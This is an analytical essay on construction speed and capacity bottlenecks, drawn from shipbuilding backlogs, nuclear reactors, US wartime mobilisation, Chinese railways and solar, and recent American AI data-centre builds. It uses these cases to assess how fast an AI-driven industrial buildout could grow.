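All of these times are for single projects, built at whatever level of activity their industry had at the time. When orders rise suddenly, the number of suppliers, skilled crews and experienced managers cannot grow as quickly. Suppose a country's shipyards can finish 40 ships a year and each ship takes a year of work. If owners order 40 ships a year, each waits a year, but if they order 120 at once, the last owners wait three years. The yards may also raise their prices, which shortens the queue because some owners give up.

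The yards in this example deliver 40 ships every year, however long the backlog. For the growth of an industrial base, the important figures are this delivery rate and how soon new yards can raise it.

In *Time to Build and Fluctuations in Bulk Shipping* (2014), Kalouptsidi studied the queue of orders for bulk carriers, the ships that carry cargoes like coal and wheat. In her model, as described in the survey *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), a firm deciding whether to order a ship considers the age of the existing fleet, the demand for shipping and the number of ships that yards are due to deliver in each future period. The more ships are on order, the later a new one will arrive. Kalouptsidi used second-hand sales to estimate what ships were worth to their owners.

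She then compared three versions of the market, in which the wait grew with the backlog, stayed constant, or did not exist. Prices were highest in the first and lowest in the last, so longer queues in busy periods raised prices beyond the effect of an ordinary construction lag. This result depends on her model of how firms decide, and it measures the harm in prices, not in months of delay.

*Disentangling demand and supply shocks in the shipping freight market* puts the delivery time for a new ship at 18 months or more, depending on how much yard capacity is free. Ifchor Galbraiths' *Average lead time for new bulk carrier orders have risen* (2025) reports that the average lead time for a bulk carrier passed two and a half years in April 2025, the longest in seven years. The shipbroker blamed limited yard capacity and a surge in orders for container ships, which got the building slots because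 they earn the yards more. A busy market therefore added about a year to the shortest usual wait, which is a large delay for a shipping firm but much smaller than the differences between types of facility.

A larger boom came before the financial crisis of 2008. Orders for bulk carriers rose from less than a tenth of the existing fleet in 2001 to more than three-quarters in August 2008. According to bulk-online's *Shipbuilding*, the consultancy Drewry calculated that yards would have to roughly double their output to deliver everything scheduled for 2009. Drewry thought this unlikely and noted that many ships were already late. Promised dates are least reliable during such booms because yards set them assuming capacity they do not yet have.

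### Crowding in reactors and in ordinary booms

Csereklyei and colleagues also tested whether reactors took longer to build when more of them were under construction. They used a statistical model to estimate the chance that an unfinished reactor would join the grid in a given month. Other things being equal, that chance was 1.6 per cent lower for each additional reactor under construction, or about 15 per cent lower for ten more.

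Competition for suppliers could explain this, but so could growing public opposition as reactors become more visible, or less urgency to build another in a country that already has many. The paper also warns that the United States may dominate the result, since it had the most reactors and the greatest variety of designs. Ten reactors of one design might not slow each other down in the same way, and might even be built faster as builders gain experience.

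In the same study, reactors also went up faster in countries whose economies grew faster during the first five years of work. The effect was small. Growth that was a tenth higher, such as 1.1 per cent a year instead of 1 per cent, shortened the expected build by up to three months. The study attributes this to easier finance and rising demand for electricity. Koeva Brooks, however, found no difference in factory build times between booms and recessions. Perhaps the extra money and urgency in an ordinary boom make up for the competition over crews, or perhaps such booms are too mild to use up the available capacity. An AI-driven buildout would be much larger than an ordinary boom, so her finding is only weak evidence that it would avoid queues.

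### Surges in public investment

Presbitero (2016), in *Too much and too fast?*, examined World Bank projects approved in 80 countries between 1970 and 2007 and found that those undertaken during a surge in public investment were less likely to succeed. The effect was relatively small, especially in poor countries with little capital. This is a little surprising if the cause is a shortage of skills and institutions, because poor countries usually have less of both. Perhaps they also have more good projects waiting, so even a hurried choice does some good. Success is also a broader measure than speed, since a project can fail for reasons unrelated to how fast it was built.

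*On the Capacity to Absorb Public Investment* (Gurara, Kpodar and colleagues, 2020) examines costs instead, using data on 3,322 road projects in 99 developing countries between 1984 and 2008. It compares each project's cost per kilometre with the country's public investment as a share of gross domestic product (GDP), allowing for terrain, rainfall, type of road work, source of finance and other differences.

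Costs fell as small programmes grew, then began to rise once public investment reached about 10 per cent of GDP. In the third of countries that got the least infrastructure for their money, costs began to rise at about 7 per cent. There, an increase in public investment from 8 to 15 per cent of GDP was associated with a 38 per cent rise in the cost of a road. In the more efficient countries, the same increase was associated with a rise of only 3 per cent. For the whole sample, the published coefficients imply a rise of about 6 per cent at most. The highest level of public investment in the study's summary table is 11.5 per cent of GDP, so the figures for 15 per cent seem to go beyond most of the data.

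Even the largest of these increases would not cancel out the extra spending. Going from 8 to 15 per cent means spending almost 1.9 times as much. If each road costs 38 per cent more, the money still buys about 36 per cent more road. In the more efficient countries it buys about 82 per cent more. (This assumes that GDP stays the same and that other public works become dearer at the same rate as roads.)

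The results for sudden surges are harder to use. Gurara and colleagues report that when public investment is 5 to 7 per cent of GDP, roads cost 22 to 40 per cent more during a surge than during gradual growth. Elsewhere they write that the difference is not clearly visible when investment is between 5 and 10 per cent of GDP. Their published coefficients for the whole sample also conflict with the reported increase, because they imply that a surge makes roads more expensive only when public investment is below about 4 per cent of GDP or above about 11 per cent.

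The study does not measure build times, and about 45 per cent of its costs are estimates made before work began, but it helps to identify what runs short. It lists project managers, regulators and administrative staff as well as equipment and port capacity. When a government has too few of these people, it pays contractors late, cancels contracts and changes designs halfway through. In Ethiopia, for example, public investment rose from 11 per cent of GDP in 2010 to 16 per cent by 2016, and the average cost overrun rose from 58 to 76 per cent. In about 92 per cent of the projects with rising costs, the overruns came from incomplete or changed designs. Large programmes also make it easier to hide bribes and inflated bills.

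AI systems might remove much of this part of the problem by completing designs before work starts and checking invoices, but unloading more ships in a crowded port would still take cranes and berths. Neither study separates the shortage of management from the shortage of equipment, so they don't show how much of the effect would remain if good management were plentiful.

### What happens when capacity grows

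Ordinary build times reflect how people organise industry now, including how much they are willing to pay for speed. Fernandes and Rigato found direct evidence of this in India. After audits by the country's central bank began in 2015, some banks had to set aside more money for bad loans and lent less. Firms that relied on those banks started fewer projects but finished existing ones sooner. For a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to the affected banks, the chance of completing a project in a given quarter rose by 6 per cent, and new starts fell by 7.5 per cent. Firms mainly sped up projects that were already close to completion, which would bring in money soonest.

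The effect is small, but it means these builders could have worked faster. Two years for a factory or six for a reactor is therefore not a physical minimum. An owner who valued time more highly, as an AI system in a race with competitors or with humans might, could pay for extra shifts and faster deliveries. How much time this would save on average is uncertain, because the firms in the study responded to a modest change in their finances and, under the study's modelling assumptions, each further acceleration costs more than the last.

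The evidence on crowding is limited in a different way, because it mostly covers the first years after demand rises, before suppliers have had time to expand. Gurara and colleagues regard the cost increases they found as short-term adjustment costs. In shipbuilding, capacity does respond to high prices. Splash247's *Shipping cycles*, a trade column, describes how new yards opened on undeveloped sites and were larger and better equipped than the ones that had closed. The columnist estimates that the labour needed to build a mid-sized bulk carrier fell by about three-quarters in their lifetime. This is only one person's estimate, but it suggests that builders can remove a bottleneck and also make the work more efficient.

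Leaving backlogs out of a growth model amounts to assuming that this expansion has already happened. That could be reasonable for a buildout lasting decades, but it is much harder to defend for the first two or three years, when builders would be ordering from today's suppliers. New suppliers also need their own factories, and they must wait for the same crews and equipment to build them.

Added capacity also does not always last. Companies that expect a boom to end have little reason to keep spare yards open for the next one. In late 2023, the Baltic Exchange's *Baltic Investor Index Quarterly* reported about 150 active shipyards, the fewest since 2005, and a lead time of more than three years for ships of all kinds, the longest since 2010. Many of those yards do not build every type of ship, and owners could still get some bulk carriers in 30 months.

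The nuclear industry would have to expand much more to meet governments' present ambitions. *World Nuclear Outlook Report 2026*, from the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body, counts eleven construction starts in 2025, nine in China and two in Russia, and three new reactors connected to the grid. Tripling the world's nuclear capacity by 2050 would eventually require a build rate about six times the current one. Finishing each reactor faster would help, but most of the increase would have to come from building more reactors at the same time, which would require several times as many trained crews and factories for reactor parts.

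## National programmes that tried to repeat fast builds

Governments have several times tried to build the same complex thing in large numbers, as the nuclear industry would now have to do. The United States did this with cargo ships, aircraft and rubber plants in the Second World War, France with reactors from the 1970s, and China more recently with reactors, railways and solar power. These programmes allow the fastest build to be compared with the average one, and show whether the average improved.

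### Liberty ships

The first Liberty ship, the *Patrick Henry*, took eight months from keel-laying in April 1941 to delivery at the end of December. By the middle of the war the average was 42 days, almost six times faster. The *Robert E. Peary* was delivered just over a week after its keel-laying, between five and six times faster than that average. Most of the 2,751 Liberty ships were built after the *Peary*, but none was built faster.

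The Liberty ship programme achieved its volume by building many ships at once. It lasted about four and a half years and averaged 70 days a ship, so more than a hundred hulls must have been in progress on a typical day. If every yard had built ships as fast as the *Peary* was built, thirteen berths could have launched the same fleet, given enough prefabricated sections.

New yards were also inefficient at first. *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996) plots output per hour worked in the yards of the US Maritime Commission, which ran the programme. Output per hour fell early on, while workers were learning their trades and few ships were finished, and began to rise steadily only towards the end of 1942. The *Peary* was launched that November, when the average yard had barely started to improve.

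### Learning, capital and cracked hulls

Economists often use Liberty ships as the standard example of learning by doing, the usual explanation for the learning curve. If learning explains the gains in building speed, any builder who repeats a design often enough can expect similar gains. But if the gains came from extra cranes and welding equipment, someone will have to make that equipment again for the next programme.

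Thompson (1997), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, examined the historical records of Calship, one of the largest yards. Output per worker there rose as capital per worker increased and quality fell, measured by the probability that a ship would develop fractures serious enough to endanger its crew. The added capital and lower quality, together with changes in production methods and capacity use, explained virtually all of the increase in output per worker, leaving almost none to attribute to learning. In the version he published in 2001, Thompson still found that earlier studies had overstated learning because they lacked good figures on investment, but he attributed a real share of the gains to it.

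Long production runs helped in ways that are hard to attribute to either equipment or learning alone. Landon-Lane and Rockoff cite interviews in which people who had built wartime destroyers named a standard template for cutting parts as one source of savings. A template is equipment, but it is worth making only when a yard expects to cut the same part many times, and someone has to learn what shape it should be.

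An industrial base needs many builders, most of them new, so it also matters whether yards learned from each other. Thornton and Thompson (2001), in *Learning from Experience and Learning from Others*, found that learning from other yards may have added more to productivity than a yard's own experience, although each yard gained only a little from any given ship built elsewhere. Both can be true because the other yards built so many ships. For example, if a yard learned a tenth as much from each ship built elsewhere as from each of its own, and the other yards built twenty times as many ships, it would learn twice as much from their ships as from its own.

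The yards also seem to have retained what they learned. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, estimated much lower rates of forgetting than earlier studies of the same programme. These findings suggest that fast builds can be repeated, but only where all the yards are building one design for one customer and have no commercial secrets to protect.

### The feasibility dispute

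Shipbuilding was one of many American programmes drawing on the same steel, copper and labour. After the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the government raised its targets for almost everything. The War Production Board, the new agency in charge of the war economy, set up a Planning Committee to check whether the country could meet them. Robert Nathan chaired the committee and the economist Simon Kuznets ran its analysis. They compared the military's demands with national output and the labour force, as Edelstein describes in *The size of the U.S. armed forces during World War II* (2001).

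The Civilian Production Administration's *Minutes of the Planning Committee of the War Production Board* (1946) show that in February 1942 the committee had an analysis putting the most the country could spend on munitions and war construction at 40 billion dollars that year and 60 billion in 1943. The plans of December 1941 had come to 35 billion for 1942, which was within that limit. The government then expanded its plans for the navy, the merchant fleet, arms for allies and war plants, which raised the total to 47 billion. None of the increases was absurd on its own. Donald Nelson, who headed the board, decided to aim for 47 billion anyway.

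By October 1942 the problem had grown. The armed services wanted about $92 billion of production in 1943, and work left over from 1942 brought the total to $97 billion. Kuznets thought $75 billion was feasible. He had already found that each procurement agency set its own objectives without considering the others' claims on resources, and that no organisation was responsible for the total.

The physical figures supported the same conclusion. Stacy May, the board's head of statistics, reported that copper would fall 26 per cent short of requirements and aluminium 14 per cent. Steel would be only 3 per cent short on average over the eighteen months to the end of 1943, but 11 per cent short in the last quarter of 1942. Nathan warned that yearly totals hid such shortages. A plant cannot use in March the metal that arrives in October, and a surplus of one component does not make up for a shortage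 of another.

Kuznets proposed keeping the 49 billion dollars for aircraft, merchant ships and aid to allies, and cutting all other spending, mostly on the ground army and new facilities, from 48 billion to 26 billion. The overall target was about 30 per cent above capacity, so protecting some programmes meant cutting the rest almost in half.

The army's head of supply, General Brehon Somervell, opposed the committee but admitted that the 1942 targets would probably be met three months late. Kuznets thought that planning for this delay would have much the same effect as cutting the year's targets and might annoy fewer people. The debate was partly about whether the United States could equip and ship enough forces to invade Europe in 1943, as the Hoover Institution's *Jim Lacey. Keep From All Thoughtful Men*, a review of a book on the dispute, explains.

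On 13 October the board decided to tell the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, that the country could not achieve the combined programme. In a memorandum six days later, Nelson gave the figure of 75 billion dollars and suggested moving some deliveries into 1944. According to HistoryNet, the military accepted that its objectives should not far exceed the estimated maximum. In November the Joint Chiefs cut the 1943 programme to about 80 billion dollars.

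It is hard to say exactly how accurate the 75 billion dollar estimate was, because it evidently does not measure the same thing as the series that Landon-Lane and Rockoff reproduce. That series, which uses 1943 costs, gives 79.8 billion dollars for munitions, war construction and new war plants in 1943, close to the estimate, but it gives 66 billion for 1942, far above the 40 billion that the planners had thought possible.

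Aircraft are easier to check because people counted them. The target for 1943 was 125,000 planes, with a proposal to raise it to 131,000. The committee doubted that industry could make more than 112,000. American factories made 96,379 in 1944, when more planes left the factories than in any other year of the war, according to *Industrial Mobilization*, a history of the American war economy. Even the sceptics' figure for 1943 was too high. (The planes were getting heavier, so the count understates the growth in output. May had complained that the target ignored weight.)

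The shortages may have been overstated. One committee member, Fred Searls, thought some military requirements were exaggerated and had little to do with productive capacity. Later figures support his view. In the last quarter of 1943, government agencies asked for 27 per cent more carbon steel than the mills were expected to supply. The board gave them less than they wanted, yet they passed on only about 95 per cent of that allotment to their main manufacturers. Landon-Lane and Rockoff conclude that the metals were no longer very scarce by then. Copper output peaked in June 1943, aluminium in October and steel the following March, and each then fell because orders fell.

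The worst shortages lasted perhaps eighteen months, until new capacity and smaller programmes ended them. That is short for a country at war, but a forecast that the whole industrial base will double in a year cannot hold if shortages last that long.

### When every project has priority

Before the government rationed metals by quantity, it tried to speed up important contracts by rating them. Manufacturers had to fill orders rated A-1 before those rated A-2, and so on. Officials had an incentive to give their own projects the top rating, and contractors could pass it on to their suppliers. Soon an A-1 rating meant little more than permission to look for materials. In November 1941 the government split A-1 into ten grades, from A-1-a to A-1-j, and later it added ratings above them. Landon-Lane and Rockoff call this "priorities inflation". Priority with suppliers helps a record builder, but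 it would lose its value in the same way if every site had it.

The replacement, the Controlled Materials Plan, allotted fixed quantities of steel, copper and aluminium to each agency from 1943. Fourteen agencies had a claim on the metals, including the Navy, the Maritime Commission, the petroleum administration and the Office of Rubber Director, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Interrelated Methods Distribution Materials and Fabricated Parts* (1943).

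Rubber became urgent because Japan's conquests in South-East Asia cut off about nine-tenths of America's natural supply. The government paid for some fifty plants to make synthetic rubber and its ingredients. Many resembled oil refineries and needed the same valves, compressors and heat exchangers as the refineries being built to make high-octane aviation fuel. The Navy's escort ships, which protected convoys from submarines, also needed some of those parts. Time's *Business Struggle for Power* describes the three programmes' fight over components as one cause of an open split in the War Production Board. William Jeffers, the rubber director, got 43.6 per cent of what he had wanted.

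The rubber programme still succeeded, with the country's output of synthetic rubber rising from less than 10,000 tons in 1941 to more than 700,000 in 1944. But it had protected priority for supplies. In October 1942 the planners had considered taking machine tools and components from other programmes to reach the aircraft target, and rejected the idea partly because it would have hurt the rubber programme. Rubber plants, refineries and escort ships competed for a few of the same parts further up the supply chain, and a separate schedule for each would not have shown the conflict.

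### Tools and steel before ships

In the American war economy, too, some production had to wait for other production. An engine factory could not produce anything until someone had built its machine tools, the lathes and milling machines that cut metal parts. Machine tool output peaked in 1942, about a year before munitions output as a whole. In October 1942, aircraft planners listed their constraints as the capacity to make engines, propellers and aluminium products, and the supply of machine tools, alloy steel and copper. Aluminium forgings and extrusions were a particular problem because the equipment for making them was scarce.

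Henry Kaiser, whose Richmond yard built the *Peary*, tried to remove one such dependency by making his own steel. The West Coast could make little steel plate, so he borrowed from the government and built a mill at Fontana in southern California. Work started in April 1942, and the first blast furnace was producing iron within about nine months, which was very fast for a steelworks. But the mill did not roll ship plate until August 1943, sixteen months after work started. That was too late for the *Peary*, and by then American munitions production had passed 86 per cent of its wartime peak. For the first two years of the programme, Kaiser's ships depended on steel from mills that were there before the programme began.

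Output figures for whole industries show the same pattern. The table uses Federal Reserve indexes from *The Economics of America's World War II Mobilization*, with 1939 output set to 100 in each row.

| Industry | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosives and ammunition | 424 | 2,167 | 3,803 | 2,033 |
| Aircraft | 630 | 1,706 | 1,842 | 2,805 |
| Shipbuilding | 375 | 1,091 | 1,815 | 1,710 |
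| Aluminium | 189 | 318 | 561 | 474 |
| Industrial chemicals | 175 | 238 | 306 | 337 |
| Steel | 171 | 190 | 202 | 197 |

Between 1941 and 1943 shipbuilding grew almost fivefold while steel output grew by 18 per cent. Shipyards could grow this fast because they used steel that had previously gone into cars and other civilian goods. Some scenarios of a rapid AI buildout cite this wartime conversion as a precedent. It is good evidence of how quickly factories can change what they make, but poor evidence of how quickly the industries that supply basic materials can grow. Steel output did double between 1939 and 1943, but most of the increase came in the first two years, when mills that had been partly idle since the Depression raised production. Aluminium offers the strongest support for optimism. Its output grew more than fivefold in four years, doubling about every nineteen months, though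 it started from a small base and the government was willing to pay for the plants.

*Industrial Mobilization* argues that there was no production "miracle". American industrial output rose by 45 per cent between 1941 and 1944, compared with 38 per cent in peacetime between 1921 and 1924. The share of national output going to war rose from less than 2 per cent in 1939 to 40 per cent in 1944. Idle workers mattered as well as idle mills. Unemployment fell from 8.1 million in 1940 to 670,000 in 1944. An economy with full employment and little car production would have had much less to convert to war production.

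New construction was nevertheless large in the industries that needed it. Floor space in aircraft factories grew from 13 million square feet before the war to more than 167 million in 1943. As the new plants became more productive, the cost of a four-engined bomber fell from about 15 dollars a pound to less than 5. Landon-Lane and Rockoff link the rise in productivity to long production runs of a single model and to workers having finished their training. They also think that the delay before munitions arrived in quantity, which people at the time blamed on bad management, may have been the time it takes to build factories, in which case better planning would have saved less time than the planners hoped.

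### French reactors

After the 1973 oil crisis, France set out to build reactors in series, under mostly favourable conditions. One state-owned utility, EDF, ordered them all, and one company, Framatome, supplied them. The country finished 58 reactors between 1977 and 1999, all cooled by pressurised water.

Build times nevertheless got longer. Reactors in the first large series, of 900 megawatts, typically took five to six years from the start of construction to grid connection, and the quickest took about four and a half. The next series, of 1,300 megawatts, often took seven or eight years. The last four reactors, of about 1,450 megawatts, took from nearly nine to twelve and a half years. Grubler (2010), in *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up*, found that the real cost of building a kilowatt of capacity had also more than tripled by the end of the programme, and called this "negative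 learning by doing".

Grubler had to estimate many of these costs from EDF's yearly investment figures. In 2012 the French national auditor published the actual costs. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2015) used them in *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power* and found a smaller rise than Grubler had. They also found that reactors became cheaper as EDF repeated the same model and costs went up when it moved to a larger one.

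EDF kept replacing the design it had learned to build. The later designs were bigger, had to meet stricter safety requirements and relied less on the American design that France had started with. The last series also introduced a new computerised control system, which caused long delays. Some of the slowdown may have been deliberate, because electricity demand grew less than EDF had expected and it had no reason to hurry.

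After 1999, France finished no reactor for a quarter of a century. Flamanville 3, the first of a new design, started construction in December 2007 and joined the grid seventeen years later, in December 2024. Thompson found that shipyards forgot slowly, but his data cover only a few years of continuous work. They offer little evidence that an industry would keep its skills if it stopped for a generation and then restarted with a different design.

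### China's long runs

China, where most new reactors now start construction, is the main test of whether a country can keep repeating reactor builds. Fuqing 5, the first unit of its standard domestic design, the Hualong One, took about five and a half years to build and joined the grid in November 2020. Zhangzhou 2, connected in November 2025, took a little over five years. Two Hualong One units at Fangchenggang took more than seven years each, a period that included the pandemic.

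On these figures, repetition has kept builds close to five years at the better sites, below the worldwide median of six, but it has not made them much faster. China is adding capacity by starting more reactors at once, which does not require record builds.

China built high-speed railways quickly for years, but expansion slowed as the programme began to meet the demand for new lines. The country opened its first line for trains running at 350 kilometres an hour in 2008 and had more than 50,000 kilometres of high-speed railway by the end of 2025, an average of almost 3,000 a year. Builders used standard designs throughout. Much of the track runs on viaducts, whose concrete beams come from casting yards set up along the route, so crews repeat the same lift thousands of times. In 2019, one of the best years, the network grew by over 5,000 kilometres. In 2025, after the busiest routes had been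 built and railway debts had mounted, it grew by roughly half that, although the crews were no less capable.

Solar power has grown faster than either. China added about 278 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2024 and 315 in 2025, according to its National Energy Administration. A solar farm is made of identical panels on simple frames, and one crew can connect a finished section while others build the next. It therefore has few of the steps that delay a reactor because they cannot start until several others finish.

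The pace was uneven, though. China installed 93 gigawatts in May 2025. At that rate, it would have installed more than 1,100 gigawatts in a year, about three and a half times its actual total. Developers had brought many projects forward to finish before less generous pricing rules took effect on 1 June, and in June they installed only about 14 gigawatts.

### What brings the average closer to the record

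| Programme | Fastest | Typical | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty ships | Just over a week to delivery | 42 days by mid-war | Down from eight months |
| French reactors | About 4½ years | 5 to 6 years in the first large series | Up to between 9 and 12½ years in the last |
| Chinese Hualong One reactors | About 5 years | 5 to 7 years | Little change at the better sites |
| Chinese high-speed railways | Over 5,000 km in a year | Almost 3,000 km a year since 2008 | Below the peak in 2025 |
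| Chinese solar power | 93 GW in a month | 26 GW a month in 2025 | Up 13 per cent on 2024 |

Keeping one design made the biggest difference. It let the Liberty yards copy each other's methods and gave them a reason to buy special equipment, while France lost part of its gains each time it moved to a larger reactor. The size of each unit probably matters too. A yard that builds a ship in 42 days gets eight or nine chances a year on each berth to correct a mistake, whereas a reactor crew gets one every five years, and by then many of its members may have left. Steelworks and chip factories are closer to reactors in this respect.

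A long series of similar builds also needs sustained demand. France built reactors more slowly once growth in electricity demand slowed, and China's railway builders ran short of routes that would carry heavy traffic. A growing AI-run industrial base might avoid this problem, since it would use its own output to expand. It would still have to keep its designs fixed or accept a slower build each time it improved them, and rapid technical progress would make that choice frequent.

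Suppliers also need spare capacity. Chinese solar developers could rush installations in May 2025 because panel factories could make far more than the world was buying. American shipyards drew on steel that had been going into cars. In both cases somebody had built the capacity earlier, either for another purpose or because they misjudged the market. Where suppliers had no spare capacity, as with valves and heat exchangers in 1942, speeding up one programme slowed another.

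Designers can sometimes avoid a shortage by doing without the scarce part. The Liberty ship had an old-fashioned piston steam engine because warships needed the available turbines and gears. The ship made about 11 knots, slow even for its time, but ordinary engine works could build its engine. When the Maritime Commission turned to faster ships in 1944, propulsion machinery and skilled labour began to limit production more than steel did.

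## AI data centres since 2024

The current boom in AI data centres is a test of whether other firms can repeat a record construction speed. Several rich firms are building the same kind of facility at once, and all of them know how quickly xAI built Colossus. According to *AI data centers*, by the research group Epoch AI, American investment in these sites and their hardware and networks reached 1.4 per cent of GDP in early 2026, twice its earlier share. Epoch AI estimates each site's power and computing capacity from satellite images and permits, which makes it possible to compare what builders promised with what they delivered.

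### xAI's second attempt

xAI, now called SpaceXAI, bought a warehouse of a million square feet in Memphis on 7 March 2025 to house a much larger cluster, Colossus 2. By 22 August Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues counted 119 chillers on the site, enough to cool roughly 200 megawatts of computers. They wrote that xAI had done in six months what took Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI 15. Bisnow then reported the 200 megawatts as "up and running", which was premature. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), the gas turbines were in place on 8 September but not fully connected, and the first cluster came online around 19 October.

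The first phase of xAI's Colossus 2, of 239 megawatts, took about seven and a half months from purchase to operation. OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, which Crusoe built and Oracle equipped, took almost 19 months from the start of land clearing to reach a similar 206 megawatts, based on the dates in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026). xAI was about two and a half times as fast, as in the original comparison, although it again started with a building. Colossus 2 took longer than the 122 days Musk claimed for the first Colossus, but it opened with nearly three times the computing capacity, so xAI's first record was evidently not just luck.

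Some of the resources that helped xAI build quickly were in short supply, though. It bought a former power station across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where regulators let it run gas turbines for up to a year without a permit. It rented many of the turbines from Solaris Energy Infrastructure. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that about 400 of the 600 megawatts in Solaris's fleet were serving xAI, which also accounted for 67 per cent of the firm's order book. They expected xAI to take most of the rest too, leaving little for a rival.

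The next stage, xAI's Colossus 2, went more slowly than expected. In September 2025 Bisnow wrote that it could reach a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) within three months. Musk later announced that it had reached that scale, but 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reports that an Epoch AI satellite image showed only about 350 megawatts of cooling at the time. Epoch AI estimates that the site's computers had 490 megawatts of power in April 2026 and 946 in June.

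### Five forecasts of a gigawatt

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) forecast that five American sites would each reach a gigawatt between 1 and 3.6 years after construction began. None of the five had reached a gigawatt by then, so these times were partly projections, and the one-year figure was xAI's own target for Colossus 2.

The forecasts were for *facility power*, the electricity supplied to a whole site, including its cooling. Epoch now ranks sites by *IT power*, the electricity supplied to the computing hardware alone. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) converts IT power to facility power by multiplying by about 1.2 for firms such as Google and Amazon and by 1.4 for most others. The last two columns of the table apply those factors to Epoch's estimates for each site, with a range for Prometheus because it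 is unclear which factor suits Meta.

| Site and chip owner | Land clearing began | Forecast for 1 GW of facility power | 1 GW of facility power | 1 GW of IT power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon) | February 2024 | January 2026 | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| Colossus 2, Memphis (SpaceXAI) | February 2025 | February 2026 | June 2026 | About November 2026 |
| Fayetteville, Georgia (Microsoft) | April 2023 | March 2026, borderline | Not in the current plan | Not in the current plan |
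| Prometheus, Ohio (Meta) | April 2022 | May 2026 | January to July 2027, projected | July 2028, projected |
| Abilene, Texas (Oracle) | May 2024 | July 2026 | November 2026 | Not in the current plan |

No site met its forecast. New Carlisle was two months late, and Colossus 2 and Abilene were each about four months late. Gaps this small could partly be measurement error. Epoch AI says its estimates of IT power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time. When it lacks better evidence, it assumes that a building starts running 150 days after its roof is finished. The October date for New Carlisle and the November date for Abilene are both based on rules of thumb like this.

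Company statements can change the estimates substantially. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) cut its estimate of Abilene's facility power from 0.6 to 0.3 gigawatts after Oracle disclosed that only 200 megawatts were operational. The March date for New Carlisle has better support, because the data firm Cleanview reached the same date from its own satellite analysis in *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. However, Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* notes that SemiAnalysis, the source of the six-month figure for Colossus 2, ranks New Carlisle fourth to reach a gigawatt, while Epoch ranks it first.

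Fayetteville fell short on capacity. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* (2026) lists all four buildings as running by June 2026, with 636 megawatts of IT power, or about 0.9 gigawatts for the whole facility. Epoch now expects no further capacity there.

At Prometheus, Meta put many of its chips in tents, which are long aluminium frames covered in weatherproof fabric. According to Measured AI's *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster*, these take months to build, while a traditional building takes four years. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* (2026) reports that twelve tents at the northern end of the site looked finished by the end of August 2026, but none was running because the gas plants meant to power them were not ready. Epoch conservatively expects six of the tents to wait for power until July 2028, almost two years after they looked complete. The tents cut most of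 the construction time, but the schedule then depended on the power plants.

The original range has held up fairly well. New Carlisle, Colossus 2 and Abilene took about 25, 16 and 29 months from land clearing to a gigawatt of facility power. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* (2026) gives a median of two to two and a half years for the examples so far. Epoch added a year to this for an unfinished site in Milam County, Texas, partly because delays are more likely than speed-ups. It has since moved its expected completion date for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin from September 2027 to the second quarter of 2028 (*Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*, 2026).

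Colossus 2 reached a gigawatt between 1.5 and 2 times as fast as the median, compared with 2.5 times as fast for its first 200 megawatts. An empty warehouse and rented turbines help most at the start. After that, xAI had to put up new buildings and cooling equipment, as other developers do, and find several times as much power.

### The ordinary American build

These five sites are among the largest in the world, so they could all be exceptional. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) covers 138 American projects due to come online in 2025, representing 9 gigawatts, or 82 per cent of the capacity added in the country that year. SynMax monitors sites weekly by satellite and dates the land clearing, the first structure and the end of construction. It found that the median time from first structure to operation was five months shorter than in its older baseline, and that the earliest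 completions also came five months sooner.

SynMax's findings are the best evidence that data centres in general have become quicker to build, which individual records cannot show. SynMax attributes the faster construction to standard modular designs, closer control of suppliers and temporary structures like Meta's. It also found that very large sites are now built at least as fast as smaller ones.

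SynMax sells this data, however, and advises customers to replace their old planning models with estimates like its own. It does not give the length of the old baseline in the review, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge. Five months would be a quarter of a 20-month build but a sixth of a 30-month one. SynMax also leaves extreme delays and Meta's tent projects out of the median. Excluding them should make little difference to the median, but it hides how widely build times vary, which matters when a builder needs many sites at once.

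Meta had the fastest project in the sample. Workers began clearing the land on 27 April 2025, and the first structures stood eight weeks later. But Meta's eleven projects took longer on average than projects across the industry. A builder can easily have both a record and a slow average when its results vary a lot. SynMax concludes that the method of construction matters more than who uses it.

The review also counts nearly 600 projects that developers had announced for 2026, totalling more than 30 gigawatts. By April, about 200 of them, totalling around 10 gigawatts, looked likely to open that year. Some of the rest were probably never serious, since developers often propose more sites than they mean to build. Even so, 10 gigawatts is slightly less than the roughly 11 added in 2025. If SynMax is right about both construction times and capacity, the typical build became five months shorter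 but the amount built each year did not rise.

The two findings are compatible because the review covers only projects that broke ground. A developer who waits three years for a power connection and then builds in twelve months has a short build time and a long lead time. Shortages could even shorten measured build times if developers wait to start until they have secured power and equipment, since their projects would then face fewer interruptions. SynMax does not report how long its 138 projects waited before land clearing, so it is impossible to tell how much of the five months came from better building and how much from waiting before construction.

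### Record size and total growth

People also cite the growth of the largest data centre as a measure of how fast the industry can build. *The record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled* (Cottier, June 2026) found that the largest data centre's computing capacity had doubled every seven months since Colossus 1 opened. Epoch AI's data put capacity at the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for Colossus 1 in September 2024, 690,000 for New Carlisle in March 2026, and more than a million for Colossus 2 that summer.

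The record for power has grown more slowly, doubling every ten months according to Epoch AI. Power is the better guide to construction, because it determines how many turbines, transformers and chillers a site needs. The two rates differ because newer chips do more computing per watt, an improvement of a little over 40 per cent a year on these figures.

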